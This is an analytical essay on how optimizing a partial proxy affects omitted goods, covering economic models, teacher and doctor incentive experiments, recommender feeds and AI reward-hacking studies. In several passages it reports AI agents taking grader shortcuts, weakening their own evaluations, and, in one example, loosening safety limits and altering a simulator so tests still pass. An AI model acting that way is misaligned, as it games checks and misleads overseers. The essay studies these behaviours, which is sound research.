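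How much growth helps depends on how quickly returns to the measured attribute diminish. If each unit of effort always yielded one unit of the measured attribute, the AI would never raise the omitted one above 0.05, however large its budget. If instead the measured attribute couldn't rise above 10, the AI would spend 100 on it and the rest on the omitted one. With a budget of 10,000, the omitted attribute would reach 99.5, the level people would choose. A small internalized weight can therefore do a lot of good in a system whose measured goals are easy to satisfy, but almost none in a system that always gains from spending more on them.

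### What the fixed budget assumes

Wang and Huang assume that resources are finite, which is hard to deny, but they also assume, outside their list of axioms, that each unit of effort improves exactly one attribute. In the worked example, the feasible set is x² + y² ≤ B, which at a budget of 100 is the same kind of limit as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example. Wang and Huang therefore assume that attributes compete for resources, as Holmstrom and Milgrom do with their single pool of attention, so Proposition 1 isn't independent evidence that they compete.

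Wang and Huang discuss the alternative in one short paragraph. They write that more reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so an omitted attribute can "free-ride" on effort the AI puts into a measured one. They say, without giving a proof, that this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it as long as some omitted attribute is imperfectly correlated with all the measured ones.

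The claim is partly right. Suppose an AI runs a farm, and its evaluation counts wool but omits mutton and wild flowers. Effort e on sheep yields √e each of wool and mutton, while the same effort on meadows yields √e of flowers. People value all three equally, λ is 0.9 and the budget is 100. People would put 80 into sheep and 20 into meadows, but the AI puts in about 99.2 and 0.8. Compared with what people would choose, flowers fall from 4.5 to 0.9, as Wang and Huang would expect, but mutton, which is also omitted, rises from 8.9 to 10.0.

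The loss in Proposition 1 comes from the shared budget; imperfect correlation alone isn't enough to cause a loss. If two attributes have separate budgets, producing one doesn't increase the other, but an AI with even a slight internalized weight on the omitted attribute will spend that attribute's whole budget on it.

### How capability can create competition

Growth in capability can also start a conflict. Suppose ten plots of woodland support a good that an AI's proxy omits. Converting a plot to the AI's purposes lowers the proxy by 1 unit and then raises it by A units, where A depends on how good the AI's methods are. When A is 0.9, the AI would lose 0.1 on each plot, so it leaves all ten alone. When A is 1.1, it gains 0.1 on each plot, so it converts all ten for a total gain of 1.

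If the AI scores S from everything else, its best score with y plots left standing is

h(y) = S + (A − 1)(10 − y).

The AI's score rises with y when A is below 1 and falls with y when A is above 1. The woodland and the AI's objective are the same in both cases. Better methods have enlarged the feasible set, since the AI can still leave every plot alone and score S, but it now gives up more by doing so. Leaving one plot standing lowers its score by 0.1 when A is 1.1, and by 2 when A is 3.

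An internalized weight of 0.5 per plot would protect the woodland until A passed 1.5. Growth here makes the resources that the omitted good needs more valuable to the AI. In the square-root example, growth helped the omitted attribute because the extra effort came from outside and made further gains in the measured attribute harder to get.

The AI will convert a plot only if it gains more than it could by using the same effort elsewhere. If that effort could gain 1.5 elsewhere, the plots are safe even when A is 1.1, until the AI runs out of better opportunities. Yudkowsky's argument about Earth's sunlight assumes that it eventually does. All ten plots are lost at once only because they are identical. If A had to exceed 1.0 for the first plot, 1.1 for the second, and so on up to 1.9 for the tenth, the AI would take them one at a time as A rose, and people would have some warning.

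### More tools and more to check

Wang and Huang's fifth axiom concerns AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each tool adds at least one attribute to the output, because the AI can use it well or badly. Many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the AI passes the right results from one to the other. With T tools, the number of attributes is at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2,

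where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. Evaluating each attribute takes some minimum amount of work. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the fraction of attributes it covers approaches zero.

That much follows from the axioms. Wang and Huang then conclude that the distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. They say this follows from Proposition 1, but Proposition 1 compares the AI with the ideal at one level of coverage and doesn't compare one level with another. The worked example contradicts the conclusion. Suppose every pair of tools interacts, the evaluation covers five attributes per tool, and λ is still 0.9:

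| Tools | Attributes | Share the evaluation covers | Share of the best possible value that people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 4% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 23% |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 0.1% | 4% |

The loss grows at first and then shrinks. Each measured attribute gets 100 times as much effort as an omitted one, but when measured attributes are rare enough, they still take up little of the budget, and the AI divides the rest as people would want. If λ were 1, the AI would have no internalized weights and the loss would approach 100%. The conclusion therefore holds in that case, which Wang and Huang rule out.

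They also consider the objection that one evaluator could judge the whole result. They reply that a single score gives the AI only one dimension of feedback, so K would be 1. But in their model the AI's reward is a single sum over all K measured attributes, and the AI puts effort into each one. Similarly, a test that a program passes only if all its parts work together gives one result that depends on many interactions.

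Wang and Huang suggest a direct test: give the same model more tools and see whether the attributes nobody evaluates get worse. One of the nearest experiments is Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gave 13 language models office and programming tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut, such as copying the answer from a file meant for the grader. The models took more shortcuts when Thaman linked more tasks into a chain. But the tools stayed the same, and the sharpest rise came at the fifth task, the first whose result the models couldn't check. Thaman attributes that rise to the models' inability to check the result, rather than to the number of interactions.

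*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score an AI's output, multiplies its estimate of distortion by a factor that grows with the number of tools and is about 6.6 for ten. It caps the resulting score at 1. The documentation calls the factor heuristic, so the library's output isn't evidence for Wang and Huang's prediction.

### The conjectured capability trap

Up to this point, Wang and Huang take the evaluation in their model as given, but they also offer two conjectures about an AI that can weaken its own evaluation. They assume that a more capable AI's work is harder to evaluate, so coverage never rises with capability and may fall. They also let the AI spend part of its budget on making its output harder to assess.

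They conjecture that below some threshold of capability, the AI spends its whole budget on the work itself, because the first units of effort are so productive. Above the threshold, diminishing returns make it worthwhile to spend some effort on weakening the evaluation. They also conjecture that people may become worse off as capability rises just past this threshold, a range they call a capability trap. They compare it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while weak and stops once strong. In their version, the AI's objective stays the same and only its budget changes.

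Wang and Huang say they have proved neither conjecture. One gap they name is that the net benefit of manipulation might not rise steadily with capability. Another problem is that their basic model gives the AI no reason to weaken its evaluation, because when the evaluation stops covering an attribute, the AI loses the reward λrᵢ for it and its total falls. They therefore assume, without deriving it, that gaming the evaluation brings a payoff that grows with capability. An evaluator would create such a payoff by giving full marks to work it couldn't understand, and would remove it by giving that work no marks.

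### An argument that doesn't need scarcity

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also conclude that greater capability can be harmful, but their model has no budget. They study objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, which they call consequentialist. In their model, the AI knows how its environment works and chooses the plan that maximizes its proxy.

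Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks, on a scale where an outcome's true value lies between −1 and 1. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best people can expect from a plan that uses no information about the environment or their preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best people can expect when a highly capable AI maximizes an objective that contains no information about their preferences. They have in mind settings where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it, since an AI that rearranges the world for an arbitrary purpose is likely to ruin it. They call a result catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold, V†, between the two benchmarks.

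Their main theorem requires two conditions:

- The values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so the value of one outcome gives no clue to the value of any other.
- What the AI is able to bring about gives no information about what people value.

Under these conditions, an AI can avoid catastrophe only if its proxy contains at least

(1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about people's preferences. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome. The symbol σ̄ is the standard deviation of the value people get when the AI maximizes the uninformed objective. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

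D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

D roughly reflects how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because most outcomes turn out to be impossible to bring about, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p safe ones before the AI can expect to find one it can bring about.

Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for a coding agent, perhaps terabytes to specify each of millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying some safe outcome can take much less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, identifying one takes about 40 bits. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how small p is, neither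 of which the theorem determines.

The first condition is so strong that knowing that people like a city with clean water would give no information about whether they would like the same city with one more street lamp. A second theorem relaxes the condition by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. p is then the chance of reaching any member of a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could still be tiny, because similar outcomes may be possible or impossible together. But a broad group, such as every outcome in which a town keeps its electricity, may be reachable in most environments. If p were 0.5, the proxy in the example would need only about 8 bits.

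The theorem doesn't rely on scarcity. It has no cost function and no floors, and it doesn't divide outcomes into attributes that could compete. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy measures outages and the results of simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This makes a huge blackout more likely, but the agent doesn't take resources away from safety to use elsewhere. The argument could therefore be right even if attributes rarely competed, and it doesn't support the claim that they usually do.

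Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an AI's capability can make an imperfect proxy useful. For any limit on how many bits designers can communicate, some proxy within that limit does better than V₀ if a penalty keeps the AI close enough to the best uninformed plans. This requires only that those plans sometimes differ in how well they turn out. In the proof, the AI optimizes very lightly for a proxy that is mostly noise and only weakly reflects people's preferences, so the guaranteed gain may be tiny.

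### What happened when researchers varied capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran early experiments on whether more capable agents do more harm with a bad proxy. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood sugar and the Atari game Riverraid. They tried nine proxies and made the agents' neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, depending on the simulation. With five of the proxies, larger networks scored worse on the true goal, and with four of those five, the true score dropped suddenly at a certain size.

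One of the sudden drops came in a simulation of cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was short journeys, and the proxy was high average speed. Agents with small networks slowed the highway traffic slightly and merged, while those with larger networks stopped on the ramp and kept other cars from merging. Average speed rose because most of the cars were already on the highway, but the cars competing with them for road space were stuck on the ramp. Agents with small networks could also have stopped, but only those with larger networks learned to do it, so greater capability changed which plans the agents found here, not which plans were possible.

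Competition for a shared resource doesn't explain all the results. In the epidemic simulation, the proxy counted health and the economy but omitted the political cost of restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much sign of infection. This policy worked well by the proxy, and the political cost was a by-product. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was the game's own score. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which raised both the proxy reward and the game score. In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true goal were positively correlated, including some where optimizing the proxy did harm.

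Later tests of language models haven't shown a general rise in harm with capability. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write 30 large programs. The agents could see tests of each feature, but not other tests that combined the same features. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. The gap never reached zero, and it tended to be larger for longer programs. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a measure of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what people wanted. But some of the gap may be ordinary failure, since a weaker model may try and fail to make the features work together.

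*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed effects of model size. The researchers trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a weak AI grader that marked each answer against a checklist. A panel of three stronger AI graders gave the larger models higher marks, so greater capability improved the answers. But at all three sizes, the whole panel initially rejected about 39% of the marks newly earned from the weak grader, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

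Training seems to matter more than capability in Thaman's results. One model completed 87.9% of its tasks and took shortcuts in 11.8% of its runs, while another completed 88.5% and took none. Two models with the same base model but different later training had shortcut rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, declines to infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons between models.

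The difficulty of the task also matters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of five models playing text games, most models cheated more as the games got harder. Thaman made tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts, so that a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models took more shortcuts. As with the plots of woodland, the choice depends on how much one option yields compared with the alternative. A more capable model may find new shortcuts, but it also finds honest work easier.

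This makes it hard to interpret a falling rate of cheating on a fixed set of tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found less reward hacking in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models. Its creators could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder problems, which people tend to give to more capable models.

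## What people paid by a partial measure did to the rest of their work

No household can spend the same dollar on both housing and cars, but households that spend more on one tend to spend more on the other because some have much more money than others. Someone who saw only this correlation might wrongly conclude that housing and cars don't compete for money within a household. The same problem arises with workplaces, such as wealthy schools that have both high test scores and good music teaching.

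### Why a correlation can have the wrong sign

The biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong published a model of this problem in 1986. They were interested in animals, which have to divide the food they find between reproducing and staying alive. In the model, each animal acquires a total A, gives a share P of it to one use and gives the rest to the other. The two amounts are therefore PA and (1 − P)A. If totals and shares vary independently from one animal to the next, the covariance of the two amounts is

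p(1 − p)σ_A² − σ_P²(a² + σ_A²),

where a and p are the average total and the average share, and σ_A and σ_P are their standard deviations. A positive covariance means that animals with more of one amount tend to have more of the other. Differences in totals push the covariance up, and differences in shares push it down.

Suppose the average total is 10, the average share is 0.5 and σ_P is 0.1. If σ_A is 4, the covariance is +2.84 and the correlation is about 0.55. If σ_A is 1, the covariance is −0.76 and the correlation is about −0.60. The sign changes when σ_A is about 2. Yet in both cases, for every unit of food an animal with a given amount adds to one use, it has one unit less for the other. The correlation depends on how much the totals differ, so we can't tell from its sign alone whether the two uses compete. The same is true of correlations across AI models, because some models are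 better than others at nearly everything.

Researchers can avoid the problem by holding the total fixed and varying only the share, or by changing the incentive for people they choose at random. With random choice, the people with and without the incentive have the same resources and abilities on average, so a later difference between the groups comes from the incentive or from chance.

The two methods measure different things, because an incentive can change the total time worked as well as each task's share of it. Suppose a teacher spends 10 hours a week preparing lessons, half of them for a tested subject. A bonus for test scores raises the total to 12 hours and the tested subject's share to 55%. The untested subject now gets 5.4 hours instead of 5. If the total had risen only to 10.5 hours, with the same split, the untested subject would have dropped to 4.7. In both cases, the two subjects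 compete for each hour. An experiment with bonuses measures the net effect, which is what an employer usually wants to know. But an improvement in the work that earns no bonus doesn't prove that the tasks draw on separate resources.

### Two experiments with teachers' pay

Few studies of pay use random assignment, but two have used it to test bonuses for teachers. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. A Dutch charity offered prizes to the teachers at 50 of them for two years. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. Teachers at 200 of them could earn bonuses, also for two years.

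The Kenyan prizes were goods such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary. They went to teachers at the schools with the highest or most improved average scores on the district's exams, and a missed exam counted as a very low score. The Indian teachers got 500 rupees, or about $11, for each percentage point by which average scores in maths and Telugu, the local language, improved beyond a threshold. The average bonus was designed to be about 3% of annual salary. Half of the bonus schools based bonuses on the whole school's improvement, and the other half based them on the improvement of each teacher's own pupils.

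Both teams also measured learning that earned the teachers nothing. In Kenya, pupils took a second set of exams that the charity wrote. In the second year these covered English and maths and mostly required written answers, whereas nearly all the district's exams were multiple-choice. In India, older pupils took tests in science and social studies. The table gives the effects after two years, in standard deviations (SD). An improvement of 0.1 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile of the class to the 54th.

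| | Effect on what earned a bonus | Effect on what earned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | +0.14 on the district's exams | −0.02 on the charity's exams |
| Andhra Pradesh | +0.27 in maths, +0.17 in language | +0.11 in science, +0.18 in social studies |

The Kenyan figures are imprecise. The estimate for the charity's exams is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.11, and the difference between the two sets of exams could be due to chance. But other evidence also suggests that the Kenyan teachers aimed narrowly at the prize. The score that determined the prizes rose by 0.22 SD, and about two-thirds of that came from getting more pupils to sit the exams, for which families paid about $2. Schools also held more exam practice sessions, which in Kenya take place in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays. Pupils at the prize schools did relatively better on hard multiple-choice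 questions than on questions that required a written answer, probably because they had learned not to leave blanks. Once the prizes stopped, these schools lost their advantage on the prize formula.

The teachers' ordinary work hardly changed. They were still absent about 20% of the time. Three-quarters of those interviewed said they had assigned more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils at the other schools.

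Glewwe and colleagues note that they found no harm to broader learning, which they might have expected if narrow and broad teaching were substitutes. The teachers had found ways to raise the score that took almost nothing from the rest of their work, since the practice sessions were held outside lessons and persuading a pupil to sit an exam takes little of a teacher's time.

Teachers in Andhra Pradesh didn't come to school more often either, but those with bonuses were more likely to report extra work. For example, 16% said they had held classes outside school hours, compared with 5% at schools without bonuses, and 42% said they had set extra homework, compared with 20%. Such reports can be unreliable, as the Kenyan interviews show, but in India the pupils of teachers who reported extra work generally improved more. They also did better on questions that presented familiar material in an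 unfamiliar way, which suggests they had learned more than how to repeat textbook exercises.

### Why the unpaid subjects improved in India

Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested whether gains in maths and language explained the gains in science and social studies. Among pupils who had done equally well in the paid subjects, those at bonus schools had no further advantage in social studies and were about 0.05 SD behind in science, a gap of borderline statistical significance. Muralidharan and Sundararaman conclude that schools did nothing different in the unpaid subjects, and that pupils did better in them because their maths and especially their reading had improved.

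That is plausible, since a pupil who reads better can learn more from any textbook. But in these schools one teacher usually teaches a class all its subjects, so a teacher who worked harder all day would raise every score, and the statistical test would give much the same result. In the first explanation, paid work makes unpaid work more productive, so the two are complements. In the second, the bonus increases total effort, and the subjects may still compete for each hour. The small gap in science is a hint that the bonus also moved some effort away from that subject.

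After two years, bonuses for individual teachers had raised scores in the subjects that counted toward the bonus by 0.28 SD, compared with 0.15 SD for bonuses that depended on the whole school's performance. Schools with individual bonuses also gained more in the subjects that didn't count, although the differences weren't always statistically significant. Within the range of bonuses the experiment tested, larger gains in the rewarded subjects went with larger gains in the others.

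Glewwe and colleagues suggest a less favourable explanation, that some of the Indian tests' questions were multiple-choice and pupils may have carried over exam technique from one subject to another. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found similar gains on multiple-choice and open questions in maths and language, so exam technique is unlikely to explain the gains in these paid subjects, but it may still explain those in the two unpaid ones.

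### When everyone gets the incentive at once

Governments usually introduce an incentive everywhere at once, so researchers have no comparison group and have to estimate what would have happened without the incentive.

In 1996–97, the Chicago public schools required pupils in three grades to reach a minimum score in reading and maths before they could move up. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils met the national standard in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. This was a threat rather than a payment, and teachers at schools on probation said they were extremely worried. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago with its own earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. In the comparison with other cities, the policy raised maths scores by about 0.35 SD and reading scores by about 0.25 SD.

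Jacob compared pupils in two grades before and after the policy to see what happened to subjects that carried no penalties. Maths rose by 0.23 SD and reading by 0.17, but science rose by only 0.08 and social studies by 0.05. He interprets the slower growth as a sign that schools shifted resources towards maths and reading, but this doesn't follow from the averages alone. Even if science had its own budget, it would grow more slowly than maths, because the policy gave schools no new reason to improve it. Competition would mean that science ended up lower than it would have been without the policy. Comparing two groups of pupils in each grade can't establish that, because it doesn't show how fast science was already improving.

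The differences between pupils are more informative. At Chicago's higher-scoring schools, pupils with above-average earlier scores gained about 0.21 SD in maths and 0.07 in science. Those who had scored in the bottom tenth nationally, and were most likely to fail the maths and reading tests, gained about 0.18 in maths and nothing in science. We would expect this if schools took time from those pupils' science lessons for extra maths and reading. Jacob also cites Koretz and Barron's (1998) survey of Kentucky elementary teachers, which found that teachers divided their time between maths and science according to which subject the state tested in their grade. The survey is more direct evidence of competition because it covered hours rather than scores.

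Within maths and reading, the results look more like Kenya's. Chicago pupils also took a state exam in both subjects that didn't count under the city's policy, and their scores on it showed no matching jump. After adjusting for earlier trends, Jacob estimates that the policy slightly lowered state scores. On the city's own maths test, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills such as arithmetic, but by only 1.7 points for estimation, interpreting data and word problems. State scores still rose in absolute terms, though, and Jacob acknowledges that this may mean there was no substantial trade-off between the skills.

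Schools could also raise their results by changing whose scores counted, which had little to do with teaching. Chicago left many special education pupils out of its official results, and the share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6% before the policy to 13.9% afterwards. The Kenyan formula penalized schools for pupils who missed the exam, so teachers brought more pupils to it.

### Family doctors in the United Kingdom

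The clearest claim that payment harmed unpaid work comes from medicine. In 2004 the United Kingdom's Quality and Outcomes Framework began paying family doctors for the quality of certain kinds of care. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, compared care that earned payments with care that didn't. Paid care improved significantly in the first year and then levelled off, according to Medical Xpress' *Study raises concern over 'unintended consequences' of GP reward scheme* (2011). Unpaid care followed its earlier trend for a year, but by 2006–7 it was significantly below that trend. Doran and colleagues conclude that improving paid care seems to have done small harm to unpaid care. They suggest that practices may have concentrated on patients who could earn them a reward.

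Unpaid care still improved substantially between 2001 and 2007. Suppose the share of patients who got a certain unpaid check rose from 50% to 60% before the scheme, and the trend pointed to 70% three years later. If it reached only 67%, patients would be better off than before but worse off than the trend predicted. Only the three-point shortfall would be evidence of competition.

The shortfall also depends on assuming that the trend would have continued. Improvement often slows as the remaining patients become harder to reach, so unpaid care could have fallen below its trend even if the payments had drawn no resources from it. When critics questioned the method, Doran and colleagues agreed that a trial would have been better than introducing the scheme everywhere at once. They replied that trend analysis was the best remaining option, and that they had used a log-linear model rather than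 a straight line. A curve can allow for some slowing, but nobody can observe how much there would have been without the payments.

More years of data help to distinguish a trend from one unusual year. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review of the British scheme, combined only studies with at least three measurements before a change in payments and three after it. It also included studies of what happened when payments stopped. If paid care had been drawing time away from unpaid care, ending the payments should give some of that time back, so studying both changes provides a stronger test than studying either alone.

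### Slack, shared skills and fixed hours

The results fall into three groups:

| Effect on what the incentive left out | Where it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | unpaid care in the UK | earlier trend |
| | science for Chicago's weakest pupils | other pupils, before and after |
| | the timetable in Kentucky | teachers' answers about different grades |
| No clear effect | the charity's exams in Kenya | schools chosen at random |
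| | the state exam in Chicago | earlier trend and other districts |
| Positive spillover | science and social studies in Andhra Pradesh | schools chosen at random |

Neither of the randomized experiments found clear harm to work that the incentives didn't cover. This doesn't refute the evidence of competition elsewhere, because the experiments took place in unusual conditions. When Muralidharan and Sundararaman planned theirs, a national survey had found 25% of Indian teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half doing any teaching. Teachers with that much slack can do more of one task without doing less of another.

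Muralidharan and Sundararaman use a simple model to explain why the effect of a bonus on learning depends on how much slack teachers had. A teacher divides the working week between good teaching and drilling for the exam. An hour of drilling raises scores more, but an hour of good teaching adds more to what pupils know. Suppose good teaching adds 1 unit of learning per hour and drilling adds 0.5. If a bonus leads a teacher to work 30 hours a week and spend half of them drilling, the pupils learn 22.5 units. This is up from 20 if the teacher used to do 20 hours of good teaching and no drilling, but down from 30 if the teacher used to do 30 hours of good teaching.

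The harm also depends on how much drilling differs from good teaching. If drilling added 0.9 units per hour, the second teacher's pupils would lose 1.5 units instead of 7.5. Muralidharan and Sundararaman think that preparing for exams may not differ much from good teaching in India, where such preparation is central to education.

Shared skills are a better explanation than slack for why the unpaid subjects improved in India while Kenyan pupils did no better on the charity's exams, because Kenyan teachers had plenty of slack too. Learning to read helps a pupil in every subject, but learning never to leave a blank helps only on multiple-choice questions. The design of the rewards may also have mattered. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that teachers who share a limited prize may choose easy ways to raise the score, while strong individual rewards may lead them to teach in ways that improve long-term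 learning. In India, bonuses for the whole school had smaller effects than individual bonuses by the second year, but they still raised scores.

Whether working hours are fixed also seems to matter. In Kenya and India, some of the extra work took place in the evenings or after school, so it didn't have to displace lessons. In Kentucky, teachers had to fit maths and science into the same day, and the subject without a test lost time. A family doctor's appointments are similarly limited, though the British data don't show whether doctors moved time from unpaid care to paid care. So few cases can only suggest a pattern, especially since they also differ in country, profession and type of reward.

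### What the workers cared about already

None of these studies directly measured how much teachers or doctors valued the unpaid work for its own sake. But before the bonuses, the Kenyan and Indian teachers earned almost nothing extra for good results, and they still did some teaching. Muralidharan and Sundararaman model this as a norm that makes teachers feel bad if their total effort falls below a certain level. A teacher may also care about particular subjects or pupils. A 3% bonus adds to these motives without removing them.

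The robot in Theorem 1 gives the omitted attributes no weight and pursues its proxy to the limit. No group of workers in these studies came close to that or cut unpaid work to near its minimum. The studies therefore show how people who already care about several things respond to a modest reason to favour some of them, which doesn't test the theorem.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two experiments, one in New York and one in Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on pupils' learning. If a bonus is too weak to change how people do the paid work, we can't tell whether the tasks compete from the fact that their other work was unharmed.

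### How an AI system differs from a teacher

An AI system's effort is also limited, but its operators can raise the limit or run another copy, which a school with one teacher can't do. The extra capacity helps an attribute the objective omits only if the system has internalized some weight on that attribute or if work on the proxy also improves it.

Shared skills are likely to matter at least as much for AI, because a model often uses the same internal machinery for many tasks. Training it to do well on one measure could make it better at other things, as reading did for Indian pupils, or could teach it the equivalent of a test-taking trick, such as never leaving an answer blank. We can't tell from the experiments with teachers which is more likely.

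The idea of slack applies less well to AI systems. They aren't absent a quarter of the time, so a stronger incentive can't improve their work by raising attendance. A system that already uses its whole budget can only divide it differently or use it more efficiently. There may be something closer to slack early in training, when a model is far from the best it could do and rewarding one skill might improve several. If so, the Indian result would be a better guide to early training than to the later stages, when easy improvements have run out.

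Teachers and AI systems probably differ most in motivation. Teachers have professional norms and attachments to their pupils before anyone offers them a bonus. Developers have to train an AI system to give weight to unmeasured work, and they may do much of that training with the same partial scores whose side effects worry them. The system may still give that work some weight, but we can't assume it gives the same weight a teacher does.

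A bonus that made up most of a teacher's pay would be a closer comparison. Muralidharan and Sundararaman say the best ratio of bonus to base pay is still uncertain. They warn that a bonus that is too small may not increase effort, while one that is too large makes harmful distortions more likely.

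## Recommender systems and the user's limited attention

A feed is a list of posts or videos that a platform such as Facebook, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter) ranks for each user. The ranking system has far more candidates than anyone could look at. X's roughly 42 million daily users write about 400 million posts a day but read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says most people have more content waiting than they could browse in one session.

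However a feed ranks posts, only one can be at the top of the screen at a time, and a day has only 24 hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat attention and screen space in their recommender example as one budget that all attributes share. In a real feed, though, posts take up the space, and one post can have several attributes.

### Ten posts for three places

Suppose a feed has three places and ten candidate posts. Each post has an engagement score, which predicts clicks, likes and viewing time, and a value score, which is how worthwhile the user would find the post on reflection. The proxy counts only engagement. The table gives two versions of the value scores:

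| Post | Engagement | Value, if the scores conflict | Value, if the scores agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| G | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| H | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| I | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| J | 1 | 10 | 1 |

A system that maximizes engagement shows posts A, B and C whether the engagement and value scores conflict or agree, for a total engagement of 27. The total value of these posts is 6 if the scores conflict, the lowest that any three posts could give, and 27 if they agree, the highest possible. Posts compete equally for places in both cases, since showing A always keeps some other post out.

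When the scores conflict, each post's two scores add up to 11, so any three posts total 33 and h(y) = 33 − y. Engagement and value are then exactly zero-sum, but only for this set of posts. If someone writes an eleventh post that scores 10 on both, the system shows it with A and B, which raises engagement to 29 and value to 13. With three such posts, the conflict disappears. The conflict here comes from a shortage of posts that score well on both, and a platform can affect that shortage because people who post for an audience tend to write what the ranking rewards.

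It is hard to tell from a feed which case applies. Suppose the two scores are unrelated across all candidates, but the feed shows only posts whose scores add up to at least 15. A post with an engagement of 5 then needs a value of at least 10 to appear, while one with an engagement of 10 needs a value of only 5. Engagement and value will therefore seem to conflict among the posts shown, even though they don't among the candidates. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) warn about this kind of error in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They also cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which found that users were less likely to rate the 1–2% of posts with the widest reach "good for the world". Because the top posts fill most of the places, a conflict among them matters even if the two scores agree across the other 98%.

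### Engagement and what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts that the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see others like each tweet.

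Overall, users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 SD), but they liked the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18 SD). The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 SD), and the political ones expressed more hostility towards the other side (0.24 SD).

Some of that conflict may come from what the platform counts as engagement. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. They then used a language model to identify the values in the posts available to those users. Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's ranking promoted were negatively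 correlated with the users' own (−0.15).

Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched much less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that ran slightly against their values, perhaps because people reply to argue. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If this weighting explains the mismatch, X could reduce it by giving replies less weight, without needing more room on the screen. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. Epstein and colleagues observed X's ranking without changing it, and they had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of those interactions.

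### What a calmer feed costs the platform

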